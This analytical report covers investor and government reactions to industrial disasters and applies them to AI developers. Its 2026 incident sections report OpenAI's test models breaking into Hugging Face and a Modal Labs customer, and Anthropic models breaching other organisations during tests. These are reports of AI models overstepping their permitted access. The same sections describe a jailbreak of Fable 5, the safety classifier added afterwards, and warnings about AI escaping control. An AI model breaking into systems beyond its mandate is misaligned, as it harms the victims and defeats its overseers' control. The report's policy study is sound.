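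The Chernobyl evidence is less consistent. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1993) found that shares in American utilities with less than 20 percent nuclear power fell further than shares in those with more, which is hard to explain. Aktar used a larger sample of 99 companies and found the expected pattern of larger losses at companies that had more at stake in nuclear power and were already in trouble with the NRC. After Three Mile Island, owners of reactors near large populations had also lost more. Investors apparently expected some of the burden to depend on a company's own record and location.

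Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, found no significant share-price loss among insurers in the pool that covered American reactors.

### Fukushima and the German shutdown

Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, studied companies that owned large nuclear plants in four countries. They extended the basic formula with factors for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. The table gives average abnormal returns separately for the week after the accident and for the next four weeks.

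| Companies | First week | Next four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Japanese utilities | −9.9% | −15.3% |
| The same without TEPCO | −3.0% | −8.9% (not significant) |
| Two German utilities | −6.4% | +1.2% (not significant) |
| One French utility | −6.3% | +3.7% (not significant) |
| Seventeen American utilities | −3.2% (not significant) | +1.3% (not significant) |

The averages imply that TEPCO lost about 65 percent in the first week. The eight other Japanese companies lost 3 percent, about the same as the American average. Ferstl and colleagues call the Japanese figure significant and the American one not, but they tested whether every company's abnormal return was zero, so a few unusual companies can make the result significant. The gap between the two countries opened only in the following month.

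Part of the reason was the cost of compensating victims. On April 13, news came that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and ask other nuclear companies to help pay. The shares of all eight fell significantly that day, while TEPCO's did not. Capping TEPCO's losses would move some of *D* into *L*.

Betzer and colleagues studied Germany, where Merkel's government announced its shutdown on March 14, the first trading day after the earthquake. The three listed nuclear operators lost an average of 3.3 percent that day, or €4.4 billion in total, and were still down by €2.1 billion after twenty trading days. Thirty-five German renewable energy companies gained €1.9 billion over the same period, so shareholders in the two groups together lost only about €0.2 billion.

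Betzer and colleagues attribute these movements to the policy rather than the accident. Their check on American energy companies, whose government had not changed its policy, supports this. But the announcement came at 4:05 in the afternoon, when most of the trading day was over, so investors must have been reacting partly to pictures from Japan or guessing what Merkel would do.

Austrian energy companies, which had no reactors and expected to sell into a tighter market, gained 15.7 percent over twenty days. Swiss companies lost 16 percent, far more than the German companies, although Switzerland had only suspended plans for three new reactors and ordered safety checks.

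### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed at least 2,000 people. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, divided other American chemical companies into those that worked with similar compounds and those that didn't. Over five trading days, Union Carbide's shares lost about 26 percent, those of the similar companies 1.9 percent and those of the rest 1.2 percent. Twenty trading days after the news, both groups of competitors had recovered their losses, while Union Carbide was still down 26 percent.

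Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, also found a significant loss across the industry. The loss was smaller for companies whose earlier financial reports had said more about their environmental risks and spending. Investors may have judged these companies better prepared for new rules. If so, a careful AI developer could protect some of its value by publishing evidence of its safeguards before an attack, although a company can write a lot about safety without being safe.

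### The Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium

The oil industry offers the clearest example of a government stopping blameless companies' work. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill. On May 28 the Interior Department suspended most new drilling in more than 500 feet of water for six months. The order halted 33 rigs. It did not apply to shallow-water wells or to the 591 deepwater wells already producing oil.

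Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and on June 22 a federal judge blocked the order. An appeals court refused to reinstate it during the appeal. On July 12 the department issued a second suspension, which defined the forbidden drilling by equipment type instead of water depth. It gave three reasons, none of which depended on an individual operator's conduct: it needed time to write safety rules, nobody had a reliable way to contain a runaway deepwater well, and BP's spill was using all the available cleanup equipment.

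The department issued new safety rules on September 30 and lifted the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early. Some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium", according to the national spill commission's account, which a drilling trade association reprinted as *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Their complaint had some merit, because the department approved no deepwater well of the kind it had suspended until February 28, 2011.

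Forecasts of the damage varied widely. An energy specialist at Tulane University, quoted in Offshore Engineer's *Deepwater drilling moratorium delivers a potentially lethal punch*, feared that rigs would leave, crippling Gulf drilling for five or six years. *New Study* (2010), from API, the oil industry's main lobby, publicized an estimate by the economist Joseph Mason that the region would lose more than 19,500 jobs and $5 billion in economic activity. The Interior Department's early estimate was 23,000 lost jobs.

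An inter-agency federal report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary job losses. Almost all the rigs had stayed, and most drilling companies had kept their crews. The economics blog Knowledge Problem objected, in *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium*, that the government had started with nearly 20,000 lost jobs and got the lower figure mostly by assuming that only 40 to 60 percent of the usual knock-on losses would occur.

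Later evidence favors the lower figure, or an even lower one. In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, the economist Joseph Aldy found that employment and wages in Louisiana's oil-producing parishes rose on balance. Cleanup spending probably hid some of the moratorium's effect, so the moratorium may still have eliminated jobs.

The best estimate of the cost to the companies is the government's figure of a $1.8 billion drop in spending by drilling operators over six months, or about $55 million for each idle rig. Rig owners and their suppliers lost that business. The operators saved the money but had to wait for their oil. The government expected delays of 31,000 barrels a day in late 2010 and 82,000 a day in 2011, about 33 million barrels in all. If each barrel sold for $80 and arrived a year late, and operators discounted future income at 10 percent a year,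 the delay would cost them about $240 million. Neither figure includes the effect of the slow return of permits, because the government's report came out too early to measure it.

These sums are modest for an industry of that size, largely because most of it kept operating. A halt to training new AI models would resemble the Gulf moratorium in this respect if existing models stayed on sale. However, a delayed AI model loses value, while the owners of the oil could still extract it later.

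Share prices show a similar pattern. Heflin and Wallace's *The BP Oil Spill* examined 162 oil and gas companies other than BP. Shares in one industry tend to move together when an event affects them all on the same date, so 162 companies provide much less evidence than 162 independent ones would. Heflin and Wallace therefore compared the eight trading days after the explosion with 39 other eight-day periods. The industry's loss was not unusual, but the 29 companies that drilled off the American coast did worse after the explosion than in any of the other periods. As after Bhopal, companies with fuller environmental reporting tended to lose less.

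Their short window closed four weeks before the moratorium began, so it reflects investors' fears rather than the government's actions. Over a longer window that ran to the end of July and included both suspensions, even the offshore companies showed no significant loss. The five companies most directly involved in the spill lost $42 billion in market value within ten days, according to an analyst cited in Oil and Gas Investor's *Bernstein*.

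### Contagion and competitive gain

A disaster at one company can hurt its rivals or send them customers. Lang and Stulz separated the two effects in *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (1992). Contagion is the loss similar companies suffer when bad news about one makes investors think worse of the others. Competitive gain is the business rivals take from the weakened company. The change in a rival's share price reflects only the sum of the two, so a rival that loses 5 percent through contagion and gains 3 percent from new business appears to have lost 2 percent.

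When a large company went bankrupt, its competitors' shares fell about 1 percent on average. They fell more in industries with heavy debts, and in those where shares normally moved closely together. In industries with few competitors and little debt, rivals gained. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, which makes a gain for rivals more likely. But an AI-enabled attack could give legislators a reason to act against the remaining companies, which an ordinary bankruptcy does not.

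Sales figures can sometimes separate the two effects. In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann and colleagues used a model of car demand to estimate that three other German makes, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, lost US sales of about 105,000 cars, worth $7.7 billion, because of the scandal. Some buyers switched to them from Volkswagen, but more turned away from German cars in general. This is an example of Tirole's collective reputation, with buyers grouping companies by nationality. The estimate depends on how well the model predicts sales without the scandal. Volkswagen had also cheated deliberately, which may have damaged trust more than an attack by an outsider would.

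After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, however, Patten and Nance (1998) found that other oil companies' shares rose, which they linked to higher fuel prices. An industry can therefore gain in the short run from an event that leads to strict new laws, as the spill did the following year.

Gun makers profit from the fear of regulation, because people buy guns before a ban can take effect. After the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, Americans bought about three million more guns than usual, according to an estimate by Levine and McKnight (2017) based on background checks. Yet gun makers' shares fell by 0.2 to 0.5 percent a day after mass shootings, according to *Traders, Guns, and Money* (Gopal and Greenwood, 2017), a study of 93 shootings between 2009 and 2013. The losses occurred mainly in 2009 and 2010 and then disappeared. Investors seem to have learned that a crackdown was unlikely, which fits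 the small effect of shootings on state gun laws.

A threatened ban on open-weight AI models might set off a similar rush to download them, but free downloads would bring their publishers no revenue.

### Shares after deliberate attacks

Most event studies of industrial disasters concern accidents, but at least one covers a deliberate attack. In 1982, somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and killed seven people around Chicago. The government soon required every maker of similar drugs to use tamper-resistant packaging. Heflin and Wallace list the Tylenol study among a small group of papers, most of which found that competitors' shares fell.

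September 11 had a far larger effect. When the New York Stock Exchange reopened the following week, shares in American Airlines' parent company fell by 39 percent and shares in United's fell by 43 percent, while the wider market fell by about 5 percent. US Airways, which had lost no plane to the hijackers, fell by 52 percent. Congress did not pass the airline rescue until four days later, so investors did not yet know how generous it would be. Fear of flying also accounted for much of the loss, so the figures do not measure the effect of regulation alone.

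The contrast with accidents matters for the five-firm model, in which the culprit lost 150 and every other firm lost 100. After Bhopal, the most similar companies lost about 7 percent as much as Union Carbide, and in the first week after Fukushima, the other Japanese utilities lost about 5 percent as much as TEPCO. The table keeps the culprit's total loss at 150 and varies how much of that loss the other four firms share. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, except for *L* and *D*.

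| Pattern of losses | *L* | *D* | Spending on safeguards when each firm acts alone | Spending that is best for the five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 100 | 50 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| Roughly as after Bhopal and Fukushima | 10 | 140 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| Roughly as after September 11 | 150 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.71 |

If AI followed the pattern of the two accidents, a developer's own losses would give it most of the incentive it needed, and careless rivals would be a minor problem. If it followed the pattern of the airlines, each developer would spend less than half of what was best for the industry. As with the hijackings, the attacker would take much of the blame that makes up *D*. But travelers feared every airline because any plane might be next, whereas using a chatbot would not put its users in danger.

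### What share prices miss

Some of the most exposed companies have no publicly traded shares. The study by Betzer and colleagues omits Vattenfall, which later received more than half of Germany's compensation for the nuclear phase-out, because the Swedish state owns it. The same problem arises with AI companies, since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had publicly traded shares when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

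Researchers could look instead at listed companies that own large stakes in AI developers or build models themselves, but these companies are so large that the effect might not show in their share prices. If investors thought a backlash was 24 percent likely and would cost a $3 trillion company $100 billion, its shares should fall by 0.8 percent, which is less than they often move on a day with no news.

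Governments can also act after any event window has closed. Japan's prime minister called for an eventual end to nuclear power only in July 2011, three months after the period Ferstl and colleagues studied. In the first week, investors marked down TEPCO's competitors by an average of 3 percent. One of them, Tohoku Electric, waited more than thirteen years to restart its Onagawa plant. Either investors badly underestimated the consequences, or they expected customers and the state to bear most of the cost.

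The formula becomes less reliable as the event gets bigger, because it subtracts whatever happens to the whole market. If AI companies made up 30 percent of a share index and all lost a fifth of their value, the index would fall by 6 percent even if no other shares moved. For one of these companies with a β of 1, the formula would give an abnormal loss of 14 percent instead of 20. If an attack killed a great many people or cut off the power, other shares would fall too, and the formula would understate the loss even more. The exchanges might not even open.

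## How governments responded to AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have used an AI system to cause mass death or shut down essential services. Governments have responded inconsistently to smaller incidents. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours because of a reported jailbreak with no known victims. A month later OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, and in September researchers' warnings about AI alarmed policymakers in Washington. Members of Congress opened inquiries and drafted bills, but Congress passed no law restricting how frontier developers train or release their models.

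### Small attacks in 2025

In January 2025 a soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a rented truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. That May a man who had researched explosives with an AI chat program bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal prosecutors charged the man who had sent him ammonium nitrate. Neither attack led to new restrictions on AI developers.

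In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. A House committee questioned an Anthropic employee at a hearing the next month. The company continued to sell the tool.

In each case officials focused on the attacker, much as they did after the Oklahoma City bombing. These incidents did too little damage to show how a government would treat a developer after thousands of deaths.

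### The order of June 12, 2026

Officials became more worried in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April the company shared it only with selected partners, according to The Information. On June 9 it released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general sale.

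Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Anthropic got 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

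The legal instrument was an "is-informed letter" signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export rules, can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed this letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

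The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a license when an item is at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

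### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the decision a misunderstanding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, all frontier developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

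The administration put more emphasis on Anthropic's behavior. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another source said Anthropic had dismissed the first warnings and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the first call contained only a request to pull the model, with no details. Kessler gave Congress a third explanation, that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

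Anthropic's account of the technical danger is better documented than the government's, because the company published its test results and the government did not publish its assessment. But the tests cover only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't rule out that a skilled attacker could have got more from the same technique. Fox Business reported that the technique opened up the model's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic denies.

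Politics may also have played a part. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The White House's treatment of OpenAI that month also raised suspicions. On June 22, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released an updated cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, but Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found little sign of official concern. Two differences weaken the comparison. OpenAI presented its model as a tool for security companies and researchers, while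 Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale, and nobody had reported a jailbreak of OpenAI's model to the White House.

Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, wrote that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

### The terms of return

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and customers regained access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept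 the right to bring the license requirement back.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for danger. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more of customers' harmless coding requests. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised officials early access to the models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. It had already been doing some of this for nearly two years.

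The shutdown lasted 19 days. If a frontier model sells for six months (an invented figure) before a better one replaces it, Fable 5 lost about a tenth of its commercial life. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale, so the company would have kept some of that business. The shutdown came just after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, following a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn suggested that investors might now doubt the company's ability to keep selling its best models.

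The suspension also created work for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that called the two models and to prepare for similar controls on other developers' models.

The order did not apply to Anthropic's competitors, so in the five-firm model its cost belongs to *D*, the culprit's own loss, rather than *L*. That should encourage care, but only if better safeguards make such an order less likely. If an order would cost a developer $2 billion, and stronger safeguards would cut the chance of one from 50 to 40 percent, the safeguards would reduce the firm's expected cost by $200 million. If officials instead reacted to any narrow jailbreak, and every model had one, the chance would stay at 50 percent and the safeguards would save nothing. An order motivated by a political feud would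 also fail to reward care.

The episode could also discourage outside testing, since a report from one group of testers led to a product being taken off the market. But Anthropic opened a program for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began drafting a common scale for rating their severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials adopted something similar, developers would know better which failures could get a product taken off the market.

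### Whether access to a model is an export

The legal basis for the June order was weak. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question also counts as an export, when the user receives text but never sees the model's parameters or source code.

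In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau the power that the letter already relied on. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although the military-intelligence rule applies only to particular countries.

The government's best answer is that a rival can collect huge numbers of a model's outputs and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese labs of doing this. The essay argues that people can also reverse-engineer finished software, yet the rules do not treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

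Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. An order's weak legal basis does little to protect a developer if the order takes effect within hours. German nuclear companies won compensation for their closed reactors, but it took ten years, and a frontier model would be worthless by then.

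Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section that set up this system stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, but Commerce could still demand a license under export law.

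At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

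### Was the GPT-5.6 delay a spillover?

On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company's next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The limited preview began on June 26. The White House cleared a general release in early July, according to the German broadcaster DW.

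If the government made this request because of Anthropic's jailbreak, it is an example of the kind of spillover in the five-firm model. The request came less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, which is consistent with that explanation. The Information described limited releases as part of a "new normal" after the government's showdown with Anthropic.

The evidence for a separate cause is stronger. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The executive order of June 2 had already described early government access followed by release to trusted partners, which is close to what OpenAI did. If the jailbreak had turned the government against the whole industry, officials would probably also have objected to GPT-5.5-Cyber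 on June 22. However, the Axios source was anonymous and wanted to deny that the administration was "suddenly taking a heavier hand".

The same fear of models with strong hacking abilities most likely led to both interventions. The order to Anthropic may still have made OpenAI quicker to agree, since a rival had just lost two products. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", but that accepting it was the best path to a broad release. Only the part of the delay caused by the order to Anthropic counts toward *L*, and that part was small because the whole delay lasted about two weeks.

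### Investors and Chinese models

Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. If the government can hold back a lab's most valuable product, investors may pay less for the lab. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build around "a moving target". These comments show that some investors were worried, but an event study could not measure how much value the two companies lost because neither company had publicly traded shares.

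The restrictions applied only to American companies. During those weeks, Chinese open-weight models became more popular on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to many models. Axios links this to customers' efforts to cut costs, so the restrictions may have contributed little. Axios also cites two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to a comparable model that an American order could not withdraw.

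David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the country was abandoning its strategy for winning the race with China. The Next Web notes that several outlets linked the government's retreat to fear of losing that race, although officials did not give this as their reason. The same fear may keep an American moratorium short, which would reduce *L*. It would do less to shorten a moratorium after a real catastrophe, when the government might also try to block foreign models.

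### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's test models on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. The models had also hacked a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had breached other organizations' systems during tests, the earliest in April.

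These incidents had actual victims, unlike the Fable 5 jailbreak, but the public response consisted mostly of letters:

- Two members of the House Homeland Security Committee, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter is the subject of House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*.
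- On August 10, 29 members of Congress demanded OpenAI's logs of the intrusion and 22 wrote to Anthropic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. Another 20 asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with the companies' chief executives.
- Dozens of advocacy groups and academics asked Congress to investigate, as FedScoop reported.
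- In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called the company's handling of the test "reckless". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent his own questions a day later.

OpenAI did not release the logs. Representative Greg Casar, who had helped lead the August letters, told the company its reply was "insufficient". In CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI pointed to the detailed report it had published and the changes it was making to its security. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also investigated at OpenAI's invitation, but Hawley complained that they saw too little of what had happened. None of the letters stopped a test or a release, though OpenAI slowed the release of one of its models after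 the breach.

The response was milder partly because the models were still in testing, so officials had no product to recall, and a rule about foreigners' access to a model does not fit an American company's failed experiment. The victim was also forgiving. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

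Better relations with the White House may also have helped OpenAI. The company was seeking approval to release its most powerful model when news of the second victim came out, so the administration may have privately pressed it for changes without issuing an order. The public record may therefore understate the accident's consequences for OpenAI.

The accident drew a milder public response than the jailbreak, although OpenAI had no attacker to share the blame. This is probably because the June order was meant to prevent attacks rather than to punish anyone for one.

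### The alarm of September 2026

In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The posts spread widely, and Hawley quoted the warnings in his letter to OpenAI.

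Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the reaction in Washington a week later. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no solution that would get a vote. Several senators said Republicans barely discussed the subject at their weekly policy lunch.

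Democrats were more eager to act. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. But neither party had agreed on a plan, and the midterm elections were less than two months away.

This only partly shows how Congress would respond to a misuse catastrophe, because the warnings were about AI escaping human control and nobody had died. The warnings were not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because they involved no sudden harm to a particular place or group of people.

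### What the proposals would do

The broadest proposals came from outside Congress. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. In 2023 the institute had asked AI labs to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The labs did not pause, and the US government did not impose a moratorium.

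Members of Congress had narrower plans, most of which appear in Roll Call's account. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) describes Senator John Kennedy's bill. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) lists a data center moratorium among Senator Bernie Sanders's proposals, and the radio station WCBM quotes the conditions for ending the moratorium.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
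|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium | Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Stop construction until AI is "safe and effective", its gains benefit workers, and data centers do not raise electricity prices or harm communities or the environment |
| Company kill switch | Kennedy, a Republican | Require AI companies to have a way of shutting models down, under their own control |
| Government kill switch | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a shutdown mechanism in powerful frontier models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use |
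| Public safety frameworks | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large frontier developers publish safety plans that cover catastrophic risk, put the Commerce Department in charge, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Federal testing | Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate risks, including loss of control |

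The moratorium would hurt companies that need new data centers, however good their safeguards, but would let them keep selling existing models. The Obernolte–Trahan plan might even save large developers money by replacing several states' rules with one. The plan lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because it would replace state rules. Republican leaders were also unenthusiastic. The Miami Herald reported in June that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise preferred to look to another committee for AI legislation.

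The kill switches would help less against misuse than against AI that escapes control. The government could stop a model that was helping with an attack in progress, but it could not take back instructions that a terrorist had already received or switch off an open-weight copy on his own computer. Testing models before release seems better suited to preventing misuse, because testers can check whether a model gives dangerous help before anyone receives it.

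### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), they plan to require independent testing of advanced AI systems, strengthen consumer protection and address companies' liability. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) adds that they want rules for data centers.

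Passing a bill will be easier than making it law. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects strong opposition from the Trump administration. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the threat of a veto favors light rules that the president could accept. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Any strict law will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes until his term ends in January 2029.

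A misuse catastrophe could supply those votes. The pending bills would then matter a great deal, because Kingdon thought a disaster needs ideas already in circulation to change policy. Congress passed the airline rescue in a day and the aviation security act within ten weeks of September 11, even though the parties shared control. Democratic committee chairs can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, so a company will find it harder to withhold its logs.

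The quickest threat to a developer comes from the executive branch, which could take a model off the market overnight even if Congress stays deadlocked. In June, a cabinet secretary removed two models from the market by letter, without a vote, a public hearing or a single known victim. Trump opposes new laws but has boasted of the "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" he already has over AI companies.

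Such orders are easier than laws to undo and to aim at one company. Lutnick reversed himself in 18 days, whereas the emergency planning rules that followed Three Mile Island lasted for decades. If governments responded to an attack with such orders, the losses would fall mainly on the company responsible, as after Bhopal. That would encourage developers to be careful, provided that officials chose their targets by the quality of each company's safeguards.

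### State laws

States began regulating AI without waiting for a disaster. California passed a frontier AI law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The New Republic reports that the law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law's definition also covers deaths.

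The fines are small beside the losses in the five-firm model. California can collect at most $1 million per violation, and it fines companies for failing to publish a safety plan, follow it or file required reports, not for the harm an attack causes. Such fines would hardly affect a firm that could lose $50 billion if it were the culprit. The reports could matter more than the fines, because after an attack they would show lawyers and journalists what the company knew.

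A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans AI systems that deliberately encourage people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, told Axios that the California, New York and Illinois laws were a good first step. She also wanted outside audits and legal liability.

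These laws slightly reduce the expected cost of a backlash. A developer already has to pay for the plans and reports the laws require, so it would not count those expenses as a loss from a future attack.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

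Those laws let a judge order a company to stop unlawful or unfair conduct, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that the conduct caused them to lose money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent resources countering the conduct. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge to order a halt that Congress has not imposed. That makes a complete victory unlikely, though the case could force the companies to hand over internal documents about risk.

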